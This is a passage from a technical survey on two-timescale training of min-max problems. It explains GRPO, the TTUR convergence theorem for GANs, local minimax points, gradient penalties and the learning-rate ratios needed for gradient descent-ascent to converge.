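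Some proofs allow the features to change. In *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) prove that TD learning with a very wide two-layer critic, under a scaling like $\beta=1$, reaches a global minimum of the projected Bellman error while the features change. Zeng and colleagues place no condition on width, but in general they guarantee only a stationary point. So far, proofs of global optimality for neural critics have relied on very wide networks, with much weaker guarantees available at ordinary widths.

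### Training language models without a critic

Some methods for training language models avoid these problems by having no critic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath*. They dropped the critic partly because it is typically a second network about as large as the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Their other reason is that the critic must predict the outcome after every token (a word or part of a word), although the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

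GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the others less likely.

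The group average replaces the critic as a baseline. Because the average includes each answer's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of questions, so a question with one correct answer in eight gets about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four.

With no inner model, actor updates do not have to wait for a best response, and there is no time-scale ratio to tune. But the method needs several complete answers per question, and its basic form gives every token in an answer the same score. It also learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one and so provide no gradient.

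## What the two-learning-rate theorem for GANs proves

GRPO can drop the critic because the reward reaches the language model directly, but a GAN's generator learns only through the discriminator, so GAN training cannot avoid the inner problem. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues applied Borkar's theorem to GAN training with their two time-scale update rule (TTUR), which gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. They state that under five assumptions the generator's parameters $x$ and the discriminator's parameters $y$ converge with probability 1 to a point $(x^*,y^*(x^*))$. The two losses need not be exact opposites, so the theorem also allows the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended.

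### The five assumptions

| | Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both gradients are Lipschitz | ReLU networks violate it |
| A2 | Each learning rate has an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the generator's rate divided by the discriminator's tends to 0 | Fixed learning rates violate it |
| A3 | The gradient noise averages to zero and has bounded variance | Random mini-batches satisfy it if the gradients stay bounded |
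| A4 | For each generator, the discriminator has a locally stable optimum $y^*(x)$ that is a Lipschitz function of $x$; with $y^*(x)$ substituted, the generator has a locally stable optimum $x^*$ | Unknown for deep networks |
| A5 | All parameters stay bounded | Weight decay usually ensures it |

Heusel and colleagues used ReLU-type units in their own experiments, so A1 fails even there. Smooth units would help to satisfy A1, but they can make the images worse. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tried several smooth units in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* and kept leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs) for this reason.

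The reported experiments also use one fixed pair of learning rates per run, which breaks A2, and they replace plain gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales each weight's step. To extend the theorem to Adam, Heusel and colleagues show that it behaves like a heavy ball rolling over the loss with friction. Their proof requires Adam to average over a longer span of past gradients as the steps shrink, whereas standard Adam keeps that span fixed.

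### What the fourth assumption grants

A GAN's convergence depends on the discriminator settling and the generator then settling too. A4 assumes that both happen in an idealised procedure where the generator waits for the discriminator. The theorem shows that two models training at the same time, with noisy gradients, behave like this idealised pair. This does not follow from A4 alone, because the quadratic game from the section on learning speeds satisfies A4 and still diverges when both players learn equally fast. The theorem leaves open the harder question of whether any neural GAN satisfies A4.

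Borkar's theorem required each model to have a single optimum that attracts every starting point. Heusel and colleagues require only local optima, which makes their theorem's conclusion too strong. If the generator has two stable optima, A4 holds for each, but training cannot converge to both. For the local version, they cite a result by Karmakar and Bhatnagar that also requires the discriminator's parameters to eventually stay well inside the region from which they would converge to $y^*(x)$. This condition appears in the appendix but not among A1 to A5. Even with it, the result shows only that the generator approaches a set in which solutions of its equation can remain forever, and such a set may be a cycle.

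Heusel and colleagues defend assumption A4 by citing weight decay, which adds curvature to the loss. This makes a minimum that is flat in some directions stable, but a minimum could still disappear as the generator changes, which would force the discriminator to jump to another. Weight decay on the generator also shifts the optimum, so the stable point may no longer reproduce the data.

### Local Nash and local minimax points

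The title of the paper says that GANs trained this way "Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium". At a local Nash point, neither player can gain by a small move while the other stands still:

$$F(x^*,y)\;\le\;F(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;F(x,y^*)\qquad\text{for all nearby }x\text{ and }y.$$

Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard for GANs, because the discriminator replies to the generator. They define a local minimax point by changing the right-hand inequality. If the outer player moves by at most $\delta$, the inner player may reply within a distance $h(\delta)$, and the outer player must not gain after the best such reply:

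$$F(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(\delta)}F(x,y')\qquad\text{for }\|x-x^*\|\le\delta .$$

The function $h$ can be any function that goes to zero as $\delta$ does, so both moves stay local, but the second player's reply may be much larger than the first player's move. Every local Nash point is also a local minimax point.

At a stationary point, second derivatives usually decide the matter. Both definitions hold in their strict form only if $F$ curves downwards in $y$, that is $F_{yy}<0$. A strict local Nash point also needs $F_{xx}>0$. A strict local minimax point needs

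$$F_{xx}-F_{xy}F_{yy}^{-1}F_{yx}>0,$$

which is the curvature of the outer function when the inner player replies locally.

In the quadratic game, $F=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$, the second derivatives at $(0,0)$ are $F_{xx}=-1$, $F_{yy}=-1$ and $F_{xy}=2$. The origin is a strict local minimax point because $F_{yy}$ is negative and the minimax expression, $-1+4=3$, is positive. It is not a local Nash point because $F_{xx}$ is negative. If $y$ stays at 0 and the outer player moves to $x=0.1$, its loss falls from 0 to $-0.005$. If the inner player then replies with $y=0.2$, the loss rises to $0.015$.

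With suitable step sizes and noise, this game satisfies all five assumptions, so the convergence theorem holds and training converges to $(0,0)$. The paper's title is still wrong, because $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires $x^*$ to be stable when the opponent's strategy is fixed, but A4 makes it stable only when the opponent keeps responding to changes in $x$.

For min-max problems, the stable points are correctly described as strict local minimax points, as in Fiez and Ratliff's threshold result. Jin and colleagues prove that, as the time-scale ratio goes to infinity, the only other points that can be stable are degenerate points where $F_{yy}$ is singular. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets a local minimax point as one where the outer player is robust to very small moves by its opponent.

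The distinction also matters for real networks. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* reports experiments on a mixture of Gaussians and on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training reached stable points that were saddle points of the generator's loss instead of minima. These were not local Nash points, because the generator could lower its loss by changing its parameters while the discriminator stayed fixed.

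A local minimax point may not be the best solution, and gradient training may not stay at the best solution even if it starts there. Jin and colleagues give the example $F=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $y$ restricted to between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The outer player's best choice is $x=0$, to which the inner player has two best replies, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. At $y=\pi$ the slope in $x$ is about 0.63, so a gradient step moves $x$ away from 0.

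### A GAN with one number on each side

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, constructed a GAN small enough to solve by hand. Every real data item is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number $x$. The discriminator gives an item $w$ the score $yw$, and a high score means that the item is probably fake. The original GAN loss then becomes

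$$F(x,y)=f(xy)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The generator lowers $F$, the discriminator raises it, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With time-scale ratio $\tau$, the equations for small steps are

$$\dot x=-f'(xy)\,y,\qquad \dot y=\tau f'(xy)\,x .$$

Since $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, the matrix of the linearised equations at the equilibrium is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac{\tau}{2}&0\end{pmatrix},$$

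and its eigenvalues are $\pm\tfrac{i}{2}\sqrt\tau$. They are purely imaginary at every ratio, so a faster discriminator makes the players circle faster but never brings them closer. This is true of the full equations too, because $\tau x^2+y^2$ stays constant. When the generator reaches the data at $x=0$, the discriminator's slope $y$ is at its largest, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

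With finite step sizes, simultaneous updates move the players away from the equilibrium. If both use a step size of 0.1, each step near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by about 1.00125, or by 3.5 over 1,000 steps. If the discriminator's step size is 100 times as large, the factor per step is 1.12. Alternating updates keep the players on stable cycles, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that extra discriminator steps do not remove these cycles. With a step size of 0.1, the linearised system remains neutral up to 1,600 discriminator steps per generator step and is unstable beyond that.

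The example violates A4, so it does not contradict Heusel and colleagues' theorem. If $x=0.1$, a larger $y$ always separates the fake from the real item better, so no best discriminator exists, while at $x=0$ every discriminator is equally good. The outer function is also useless for gradient descent, since its value is $-0.69$ for every $x$ except 0, where it drops to $-1.39$. Mescheder and colleagues also tried two learning rates on this GAN and found they did not help.

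The eigenvalues remain imaginary under Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative generator loss. In continuous time the players converge to the equilibrium, but their distance from it shrinks only as $\sqrt{8/t}$. Getting within 0.01 of the equilibrium takes about 80,000 units of time, or more than 6,000 circuits around it.

### Adding the missing curvature

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for scores that change quickly as its input changes. Mescheder and colleagues studied two simple versions. The first, $R_1$, applies to real data,

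$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big\|\nabla_wD(w)\big\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The second, $R_2$, applies the same formula to generated data. In the small GAN the slope of the score is $y$ everywhere, so both penalties equal $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$. The discriminator's equation becomes $\dot y=\tau\,(f'(xy)\,x-\gamma y)$, and the matrix at the equilibrium is

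$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac{\tau}{2}&-\tau\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace, $-\tau\gamma$, is negative and its determinant, $\tau/4$, is positive, so the equilibrium is stable for every positive $\gamma$ and $\tau$. The penalty strength still affects the speed of convergence. The table gives the eigenvalues at $\tau=1$.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | circles forever |
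| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.50i$ | halves its distance about once per circuit |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | settles without circling |
| 10 | $-0.025$ and about $-10$ | approaches very slowly |

The penalty also satisfies A4's requirement, because it makes the discriminator's problem strongly concave, with exactly one best response for every $x$. Near the equilibrium this response is $y^*(x)\approx x/(2\gamma)$, and the outer function, previously flat, becomes $x^2/(8\gamma)$ plus a constant. A faster discriminator now helps. At $\gamma=0.1$, raising the ratio from 1 to 100 changes both eigenvalues to $-5$. Weight decay, the remedy used by Heusel and colleagues, also works here because it is identical to the penalty for this linear discriminator, though the two differ for a deep one.

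The same calculation explains when larger GANs are stable. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that the original GAN converges from any starting point close enough to an equilibrium, under certain conditions. The difficulty is that the loss can curve the wrong way for the generator arbitrarily close to equilibrium. In the small GAN, for example, $f(xy)$ curves downwards in $x$ whenever $y\ne0$, although the generator is minimising it. Their proof uses the fact that the linearised equations at the equilibrium have the form

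$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-B^{\top}\\ B&-Q\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero appears because the ideal discriminator gives every item the same score, so the generator's loss is flat there. $B$ measures how a change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient, and $Q$ is the curvature of the discriminator's problem. All eigenvalues have negative real parts if $Q$ is positive definite and $B$ has full column rank, meaning that every small change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient. These two conditions also make the equilibrium a strict local minimax point, but it cannot be a strict local Nash point because $F_{xx}=0$.

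For the original GAN loss without a penalty,

$$Q=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_yD(w)\,\nabla_yD(w)^{\top}\big].$$

Curvature therefore comes only from discriminator changes that alter the scores of real data. In the small GAN, the only real item is 0 and its score is always 0, so $Q=0$. Adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both real and generated items gives $Q=\sigma^2/2$ and makes the equilibrium stable.

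This is why Nagarajan and Kolter need the real and generated data to cover the same region near the equilibrium, as they do if both have a density over the whole space. Images probably don't meet this condition, because they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. The discriminator's scores can then slope steeply away from the surface without changing the scores of real images, and this slope pushes the generator's samples off the surface. Nagarajan and Kolter also assume infinitesimal simultaneous steps on the true loss, without sampling noise, and they acknowledge on their conference poster that some of their assumptions are strong.

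Mescheder and colleagues removed the condition on the data. With either $R_1$ or $R_2$, gradient descent with small enough steps converges exponentially if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The theorem covers networks in which many equivalent weight settings form a connected set of equilibria. It still assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In experiments, $R_1$ gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, while GANs without a penalty quickly collapsed to a few images.

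Wasserstein GANs have weaker theoretical guarantees. They limit how steep the discriminator may be, and in the small GAN the best slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as $x$ passes through 0, so $y^*(x)$ is not Lipschitz. WGAN-GP, a popular version, replaces the limit with a penalty that pulls the size of the slope towards 1, even when the generator is already perfect. Mescheder and colleagues prove that neither version converges in general on the small GAN with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator steps. They leave open whether two time scales could help, but note that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice.

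### What the experiments can show

Heusel and colleagues compared TTUR with ordinary training on two image models, DCGAN (an early convolutional GAN) and WGAN-GP. They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which they also introduced. FID compares the means and covariances of the features that an image-recognition network computes for real and generated images, and a lower score is better.

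| Model and dataset | Rates with TTUR (discriminator, generator) | FID with TTUR | Single rate | FID with single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 0.00001, 0.0005 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.0001, 0.0005 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 12.5 | 0.00005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
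| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

TTUR had the lower FID in every comparison. The CelebA and SVHN rows have the same scores in both columns, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Each setting had eight runs, and on CelebA and LSUN every DCGAN run with a single learning rate eventually diverged. These results are good evidence that tuning two learning rates separately can improve a GAN.

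The four DCGAN experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. In all of them the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's, although the theorem requires it to become negligible relative to the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues argue that a generator with the higher rate may still disturb the discriminator very little. That is correct, but it means that no pair of learning rates could count as evidence against the theorem.

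The WGAN-GP comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time scales either. The single-rate version takes five discriminator steps per generator step, while TTUR takes one at three times the generator's learning rate. The discriminator's total step size per generator step is therefore five times the generator's in the single-rate version and three times in TTUR. Both methods were given the same computing time, so TTUR may have won because it fits in more generator updates.

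The scores also don't measure convergence. Heusel and colleagues stopped training when the FID of the best models no longer improved, and for some models the FID later rose or diverged. They also tried BEGAN, a GAN that keeps the two models' losses in a fixed proportion, and found no difference between training it with one learning rate and with two.

The paper's toy problem, $F=(1+x^2)(100-y^2)$, does satisfy A4, but its solution at $(0,0)$ is a strict local Nash point. Such points are stable at every ratio of learning rates if the steps are small enough, so the problem cannot show that the inner player needs to be faster. Training converged fastest with a slow $x$ and a fast $y$, but it also converged with the rates swapped.

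### Losses with local guarantees, and current uses

Recent work on GAN losses has mostly followed Mescheder and colleagues in proving local stability. Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. This discourages the generator from leaving out parts of the data, but it does not stop the circling. In the small GAN, the relativistic loss differs from the original only by a constant. Huang and colleagues prove that adding either $R_1$ or $R_2$ makes the equilibrium locally stable.

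Their experiments show that training can diverge despite a proof of local convergence. On images that each combine three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations, training with $R_1$ alone diverged early for every penalty strength from 0.1 to 100. The discriminator's gradients on generated images exploded because $R_1$ penalises its gradients only on real images. Training was stable with both penalties. Models trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000 combinations, while those trained with the original loss produced 693.

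The resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an established GAN of similar size. Most of the improvement came from the architecture. In shorter development runs, the new loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05.

*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds damping to the generator instead of the discriminator, by penalising movement away from a running average of the generator's past weights. In the small GAN, this makes the equilibrium stable for all positive learning rates, as long as the steps are small. But if the average changes very slowly, training converges no faster than the average does.

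*Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (November 2026) studies the best discriminator under a limit on how steeply its score may change. As the limit loosens, the best discriminator approaches the unconstrained one, provided the ratio of the two densities is bounded. This suggests starting with a tight limit and loosening it during training, but the paper leaves open whether that would improve convergence.

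Adversarial losses are still used for specialised tasks. *CANMentor* (2026), which detects intrusions in cars' internal networks, trains one of its generators with WGAN-GP. *Probabilistic operator learning* (2025) trains a transformer to predict solutions of differential equations, with a second transformer as the discriminator. It penalises the discriminator's slope only above a limit. In the small GAN, this penalty would vanish near the equilibrium, so small circles would persist. Discriminators are also used with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) extends guarantees for diffusion models to versions that a discriminator corrects.

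## How much faster the inner model must learn

A gradient penalty can give the discriminator a single best response, but practitioners must still choose how much faster the discriminator learns than the generator. Borkar's theorem avoids this choice by letting the time-scale ratio grow without limit. For a fixed ratio, researchers have fairly sharp results for min-max problems in which the outer player's loss need not be convex, while the inner player's problem is strongly concave or satisfies the PL condition (applied to $-F$ when the inner player maximises). The required ratio depends on the condition number $\kappa$ and on whether training starts near a solution.

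### A ratio that is large enough

Lee, Kwon and Kwon (2026), in *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems*, derive a sufficient ratio by following one number through training. In continuous time the players move by

$$\dot x=-\nabla_xF(x,y),\qquad \dot y=\tau\,\nabla_yF(x,y),$$

and the number is

$$W=\Phi(x)+\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x)-F(x,y)\big).$$

The term in brackets is how far the inner player leaves $F$ below its maximum for the current $x$. Nobody can compute $W$ during real training, but the proof only has to show that $W$ decreases.

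Let $A=\nabla\Phi(x)$ be the gradient that the outer player ought to follow. Let $D=\nabla_xF(x,y)-A$ be the error in the gradient it does follow, which arises because $y$ is not at its best response. Let $r=\nabla_yF(x,y)$ be the inner gradient. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-A\cdot(A+D),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\Phi-F)=D\cdot(A+D)-\tau\|r\|^2 .$$

In the second equation, $-\tau\|r\|^2$ is the inner player's progress and the other term is the effect of the outer player's movement. Adding the first equation to half of the second gives

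$$\dot W=-\|A\|^2-\tfrac12A\cdot D+\tfrac12\|D\|^2-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|r\|^2 .$$

Only the terms with $D$ can make $W$ rise. The product $-\tfrac12A\cdot D$ is at most $\tfrac12\|A\|^2+\tfrac18\|D\|^2$, so

$$\dot W\le-\tfrac12\|A\|^2+\tfrac58\|D\|^2-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|r\|^2 .$$

The inner curvature now limits $D$. If $F$ is strongly concave in $y$ with constant $\mu$, then $y$ lies within $\|r\|/\mu$ of its best response. If the outer gradient changes by at most $L_{xy}$ per unit change in $y$, then $\|D\|\le(L_{xy}/\mu)\|r\|$. The inner player's progress therefore outweighs the error whenever

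$$\tau\;\ge\;\frac54\Big(\frac{L_{xy}}{\mu}\Big)^2 ,$$

and $W$ then falls at a rate of at least $\tfrac12\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$. Because $W$ cannot drop below the minimum of $\Phi$, the squared gradient averaged over a time $T$ is at most $2(W(0)-\min\Phi)/T$.

In the earlier game, $F=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$, the coupling $L_{xy}$ is 2 and $\mu$ is 1, so a ratio of 5 is sufficient. When $x=1$ and $y=0$ at the start, $W$ is initially 2.5, and the average squared gradient over the first 100 units of time is at most 0.05.

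The true threshold in this game is 1. The proof needs a larger $\tau$ because it requires $W$ to fall at every point, while convergence only requires the players to get to 0 eventually. At $\tau=2$ the game converges, but $W$ is rising at $x=0$, $y=1$ because the inner player's error pushes the outer player away from its optimum. Changing the weight of the shortfall lowers the proof's threshold only a little. With $W=\Phi+(\Phi-F)$, the product $A\cdot D$ cancels and the condition becomes $\tau\ge(L_{xy}/\mu)^2$, which is 4 in this game. No other weight gives a lower threshold in this argument.

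The same calculation works under the PL condition. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves that $\Phi$ has a gradient even when the inner player has several best responses, and that $\|D\|\le\kappa\|r\|$. A ratio of order $\kappa^2$ is therefore still enough.

Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan had found the same order for finite steps in 2020. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) reports that they used inner steps of order $1/L$ and outer steps of order $1/(\kappa^2L)$ on problems with a strongly concave inner side. This finds a point with $\|\nabla\Phi\|\le\varepsilon$ in about $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. (Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the length of the gradient, not its square as in some of the actor-critic results.) The count follows from the small outer steps, because while the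 gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$, each step lowers $\Phi$ by roughly $\varepsilon^2/(\kappa^2L)$, and $\Phi$ can only fall by a limited amount. *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2022) gives a quadratic example with a nearly flat outer function in which descent-ascent at this ratio takes that many steps.

### The threshold near a solution

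Much smaller ratios work once training is close to a strict local minimax point. Fiez and Ratliff proved that each such point has a finite threshold, and Li and colleagues found how large it can be. Their worst case is

$$F(x,y)=-\tfrac L2x^2+Lxy-\tfrac\mu2y^2 .$$

The outer player's own curvature pushes it away from 0 with strength $L$, and the inner player's curvature damps the motion with strength $\tau\mu$. The matrix of the continuous dynamics therefore has trace $L-\tau\mu$, which is negative only when $\tau$ exceeds $L/\mu=\kappa$. At or below $\tau=\kappa$, no step size makes training converge from every nearby start. With $L=10$ and $\mu=1$, the outer function is the bowl $45x^2$ and $\tau$ has to exceed 10, whereas the Lyapunov argument requires 125.

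Li and colleagues also prove that any ratio of at least $2\kappa$ gives local convergence with suitable step sizes. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the ratio, so at $\kappa=10$ a ratio of 100 takes about five times as many steps as a ratio of 20. At a ratio of $2\kappa$, descent-ascent needs about as many steps as gradient descent on $\Phi$, although neither player has access to $\Phi$.

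Raising the ratio further above the threshold therefore only slows training. In *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, An and Lu (2025) find something similar for quadratic games in which neither player's own curvature pushes it away from the solution. Measured in outer time, their bound on the convergence rate stops improving once the ratio is of order 1, and larger ratios require smaller steps.

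Practitioners often use a ratio near 1. Li and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 for both networks and obtained good images. This is compatible with their theorem, because $\kappa$ is the worst-case threshold and a particular game can have a much lower one. Good images are also weak evidence of convergence, as the FID results of Heusel and colleagues showed.

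### Endless circling under the PL condition

For a single player, the PL condition is enough for gradient descent to reach the optimum from any starting point. When two players learn at equal speeds, strong convexity on one side and strong concavity on the other are also enough, but PL on both sides is not. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) gives a counterexample, a smooth function of two numbers that satisfies PL in each of them. Its only stationary point is at 0, where neither player can improve, yet from a whole region of starting points the players circle 0 for ever.

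Mourrat draws the level lines of $F$ first and chooses the values of $F$ afterwards. This works because the gradient is perpendicular to the level line, and descent-ascent reverses the gradient's $x$ component. The level lines therefore determine the players' path, and the values affect only how fast and which way the players move along it.

1. Far from 0, Mourrat picks the closed curves that the players are to follow, which are rounded squares tilted by 22.5°. The level lines of $F$ are then drawn so that descent-ascent moves along these curves.
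2. Near 0, $F$ is the ordinary quadratic $\tfrac\gamma2x^2+xy-\tfrac\gamma2y^2$ with $\gamma\approx0.253$. Here the players spiral inwards, and each circuit cuts their distance from 0 to about a fifth. A smooth transition joins the two regions.
3. The level lines are horizontal only along one straight line through 0 and vertical only along another. For each fixed $y$, $F$ therefore has at most one stationary point in $x$, and the same holds with the players exchanged.
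4. Mourrat assigns the values so that these points are minima in $x$ and maxima in $y$, with non-zero curvature. On a bounded interval, that is all the PL condition requires of a smooth function that is not constant.

Replacing $F$ by $e^{\beta F}/\beta$ doesn't change the level lines, so the players follow the same paths at different speeds. For large $\beta$ the new function is strongly convex in $x$. The players can therefore circle forever even when the function is strongly convex in one player's variable and satisfies the PL condition in the other's.

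Mourrat proves that under PL on both sides, equal-speed players still converge if they start close enough to the saddle point, and cites earlier proofs that a large enough speed ratio restores convergence from any starting point. The example covers only continuous time. Each orbit has others right beside it and nothing pulls the players back to their original orbit, so finite steps could slowly carry them away from it.

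### Why a global guarantee needs order κ²

Ha closes this last gap and uses the circling to derive a lower bound on the ratio. The construction starts from $\sqrt2\,u\cdot a$, where the outer player controls two numbers $u$ and the inner player controls two numbers $a$. Players that learn at equal speeds circle in this game, but the inner player can raise the value without limit. Subtracting $\|a\|^2$ limits the value for each $u$ and gives the outer function $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$, but it also damps the circling.

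Ha then gives the inner player two more parameters, $b$, and subtracts $\tfrac12\|R(a,b)\|^2$ for a specially designed function $R$. For every $a$, some $b$ makes $R$ zero, so the outer function stays the same. Along the orbit, however, $R$ is not zero, and its gradient counteracts the damping. The inner player keeps climbing towards a moving maximum. This orbit attracts nearby paths, so it persists under small finite steps.

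Rescaling the coordinates extends the example to other ratios. Stretching the inner coordinates $\sqrt\tau$ times as much as the outer ones turns descent-ascent with ratio $\tau$ into an equal-speed game. The stretching keeps the coupling at order $L$ but lowers the inner PL constant to order $L/\sqrt\tau$, so $\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt\tau$. A game with condition number $\kappa$ can therefore have such an orbit at any ratio up to a constant times $\kappa^2$.

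Ha's theorem shows that for every fixed ratio below that level and every schedule of non-increasing steps chosen in advance, there is a game with two outer and five inner parameters in which $\|\nabla\Phi\|$ never drops below a positive constant. This holds with exact gradients and a quadratic bowl as the outer function, whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating. The theorem establishes how the ratio must grow with $\kappa$, but its constants are unspecified, so it gives no specific ratio for $\kappa=10$.

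The requirements of order $\kappa$ near a solution and order $\kappa^2$ from any starting point do not conflict, since Ha's orbit lies away from the solution. For strongly concave inner problems, Li and colleagues' example shows that a ratio of order $\kappa$ is necessary, and Lin, Jin and Jordan prove that order $\kappa^2$ is sufficient. Ha's orbit does not close this gap because it depends on the weaker PL condition.

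### The cost of noisy gradients

Ha's matching upper bound uses nearly the same Lyapunov function as Lee and colleagues, $\Phi+\tfrac18(\Phi-F)$, with a ratio of $16\kappa^2$. Suppose the outer step is $\alpha$, the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\Phi$ starts at most $\Delta$ above its minimum. Inner steps of $16\kappa^2\alpha$ let in noise that raises the function by about $\kappa^4L\alpha^2\sigma^2$ per update. Over $T$ updates, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

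$$\frac{\Delta}{\alpha T}+\kappa^4L\alpha\sigma^2 .$$

Larger steps shrink the first term and enlarge the second. At the best step size both are of order $\sqrt{\kappa^4L\Delta\sigma^2/T}$, which reaches $\varepsilon^2$ after about $\kappa^4L\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ updates. Without noise, stability limits $\alpha$ to order $1/(\kappa^2L)$, and the count is $\kappa^2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$. Leaving out $L$ and $\Delta$, the total cost is

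$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\kappa^4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Ha proves that no fixed ratio or non-increasing schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Smaller ratios can lead to the endless orbit, and larger ones slow the outer player without reducing the damage from noise. In Ha's example for large ratios, an inner error of either sign pushes the outer player in the same direction, much as the kinked remainders of Sarkar and Aggarwal did. With $L=1$, $\kappa=10$ and $\tau=1000$, the resulting outer error takes about 10 units of inner time to form and about 100 to disappear.

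The table compares this bound with two others for $\kappa=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, leaving out constants. *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (Yang, Orvieto and colleagues, 2021) proved the bound for smoothed descent-ascent.

| Method | Inner problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent (Lin, Jin and Jordan) | strongly concave | $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ = 1 million | $\kappa^3/\varepsilon^4$ = 100 billion, in large batches |
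| Descent-ascent (Ha) | PL | $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ = 1 million | $\kappa^4/\varepsilon^4$ = 1 trillion |
| Smoothed descent-ascent (Yang and colleagues) | PL | $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ = 100,000 | $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^4$ = 10 billion |

At $\kappa=10$, smoothing needs a tenth as many gradient evaluations with exact gradients and a hundredth as many when noise dominates. These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical problem may need far fewer steps. Ha shows that the smoothed method's bound holds when $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the starting point meets an extra requirement. Ha also shows that a final stage has to convert the result into a point where $\nabla\Phi$ is small. In the noisy example, that stage adds about 300 million gradient evaluations to the 10 billion.

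Ha's lower bound does not apply to a ratio that grows during training, as in Borkar's theorem, or to step sizes that rise again or turn negative.

### Methods that need less separation

Smoothed descent-ascent adds a third variable $z$, a slow-moving centre for the outer player. The outer player descends $F(x,y)+L\|x-z\|^2$ instead of $F$, the inner player ascends as before, and $z$ then moves a small part of the way towards $x$. *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems* (2024) describes this as an inexact proximal point method, which repeatedly and approximately minimises the outer function plus a penalty on distance from the centre.

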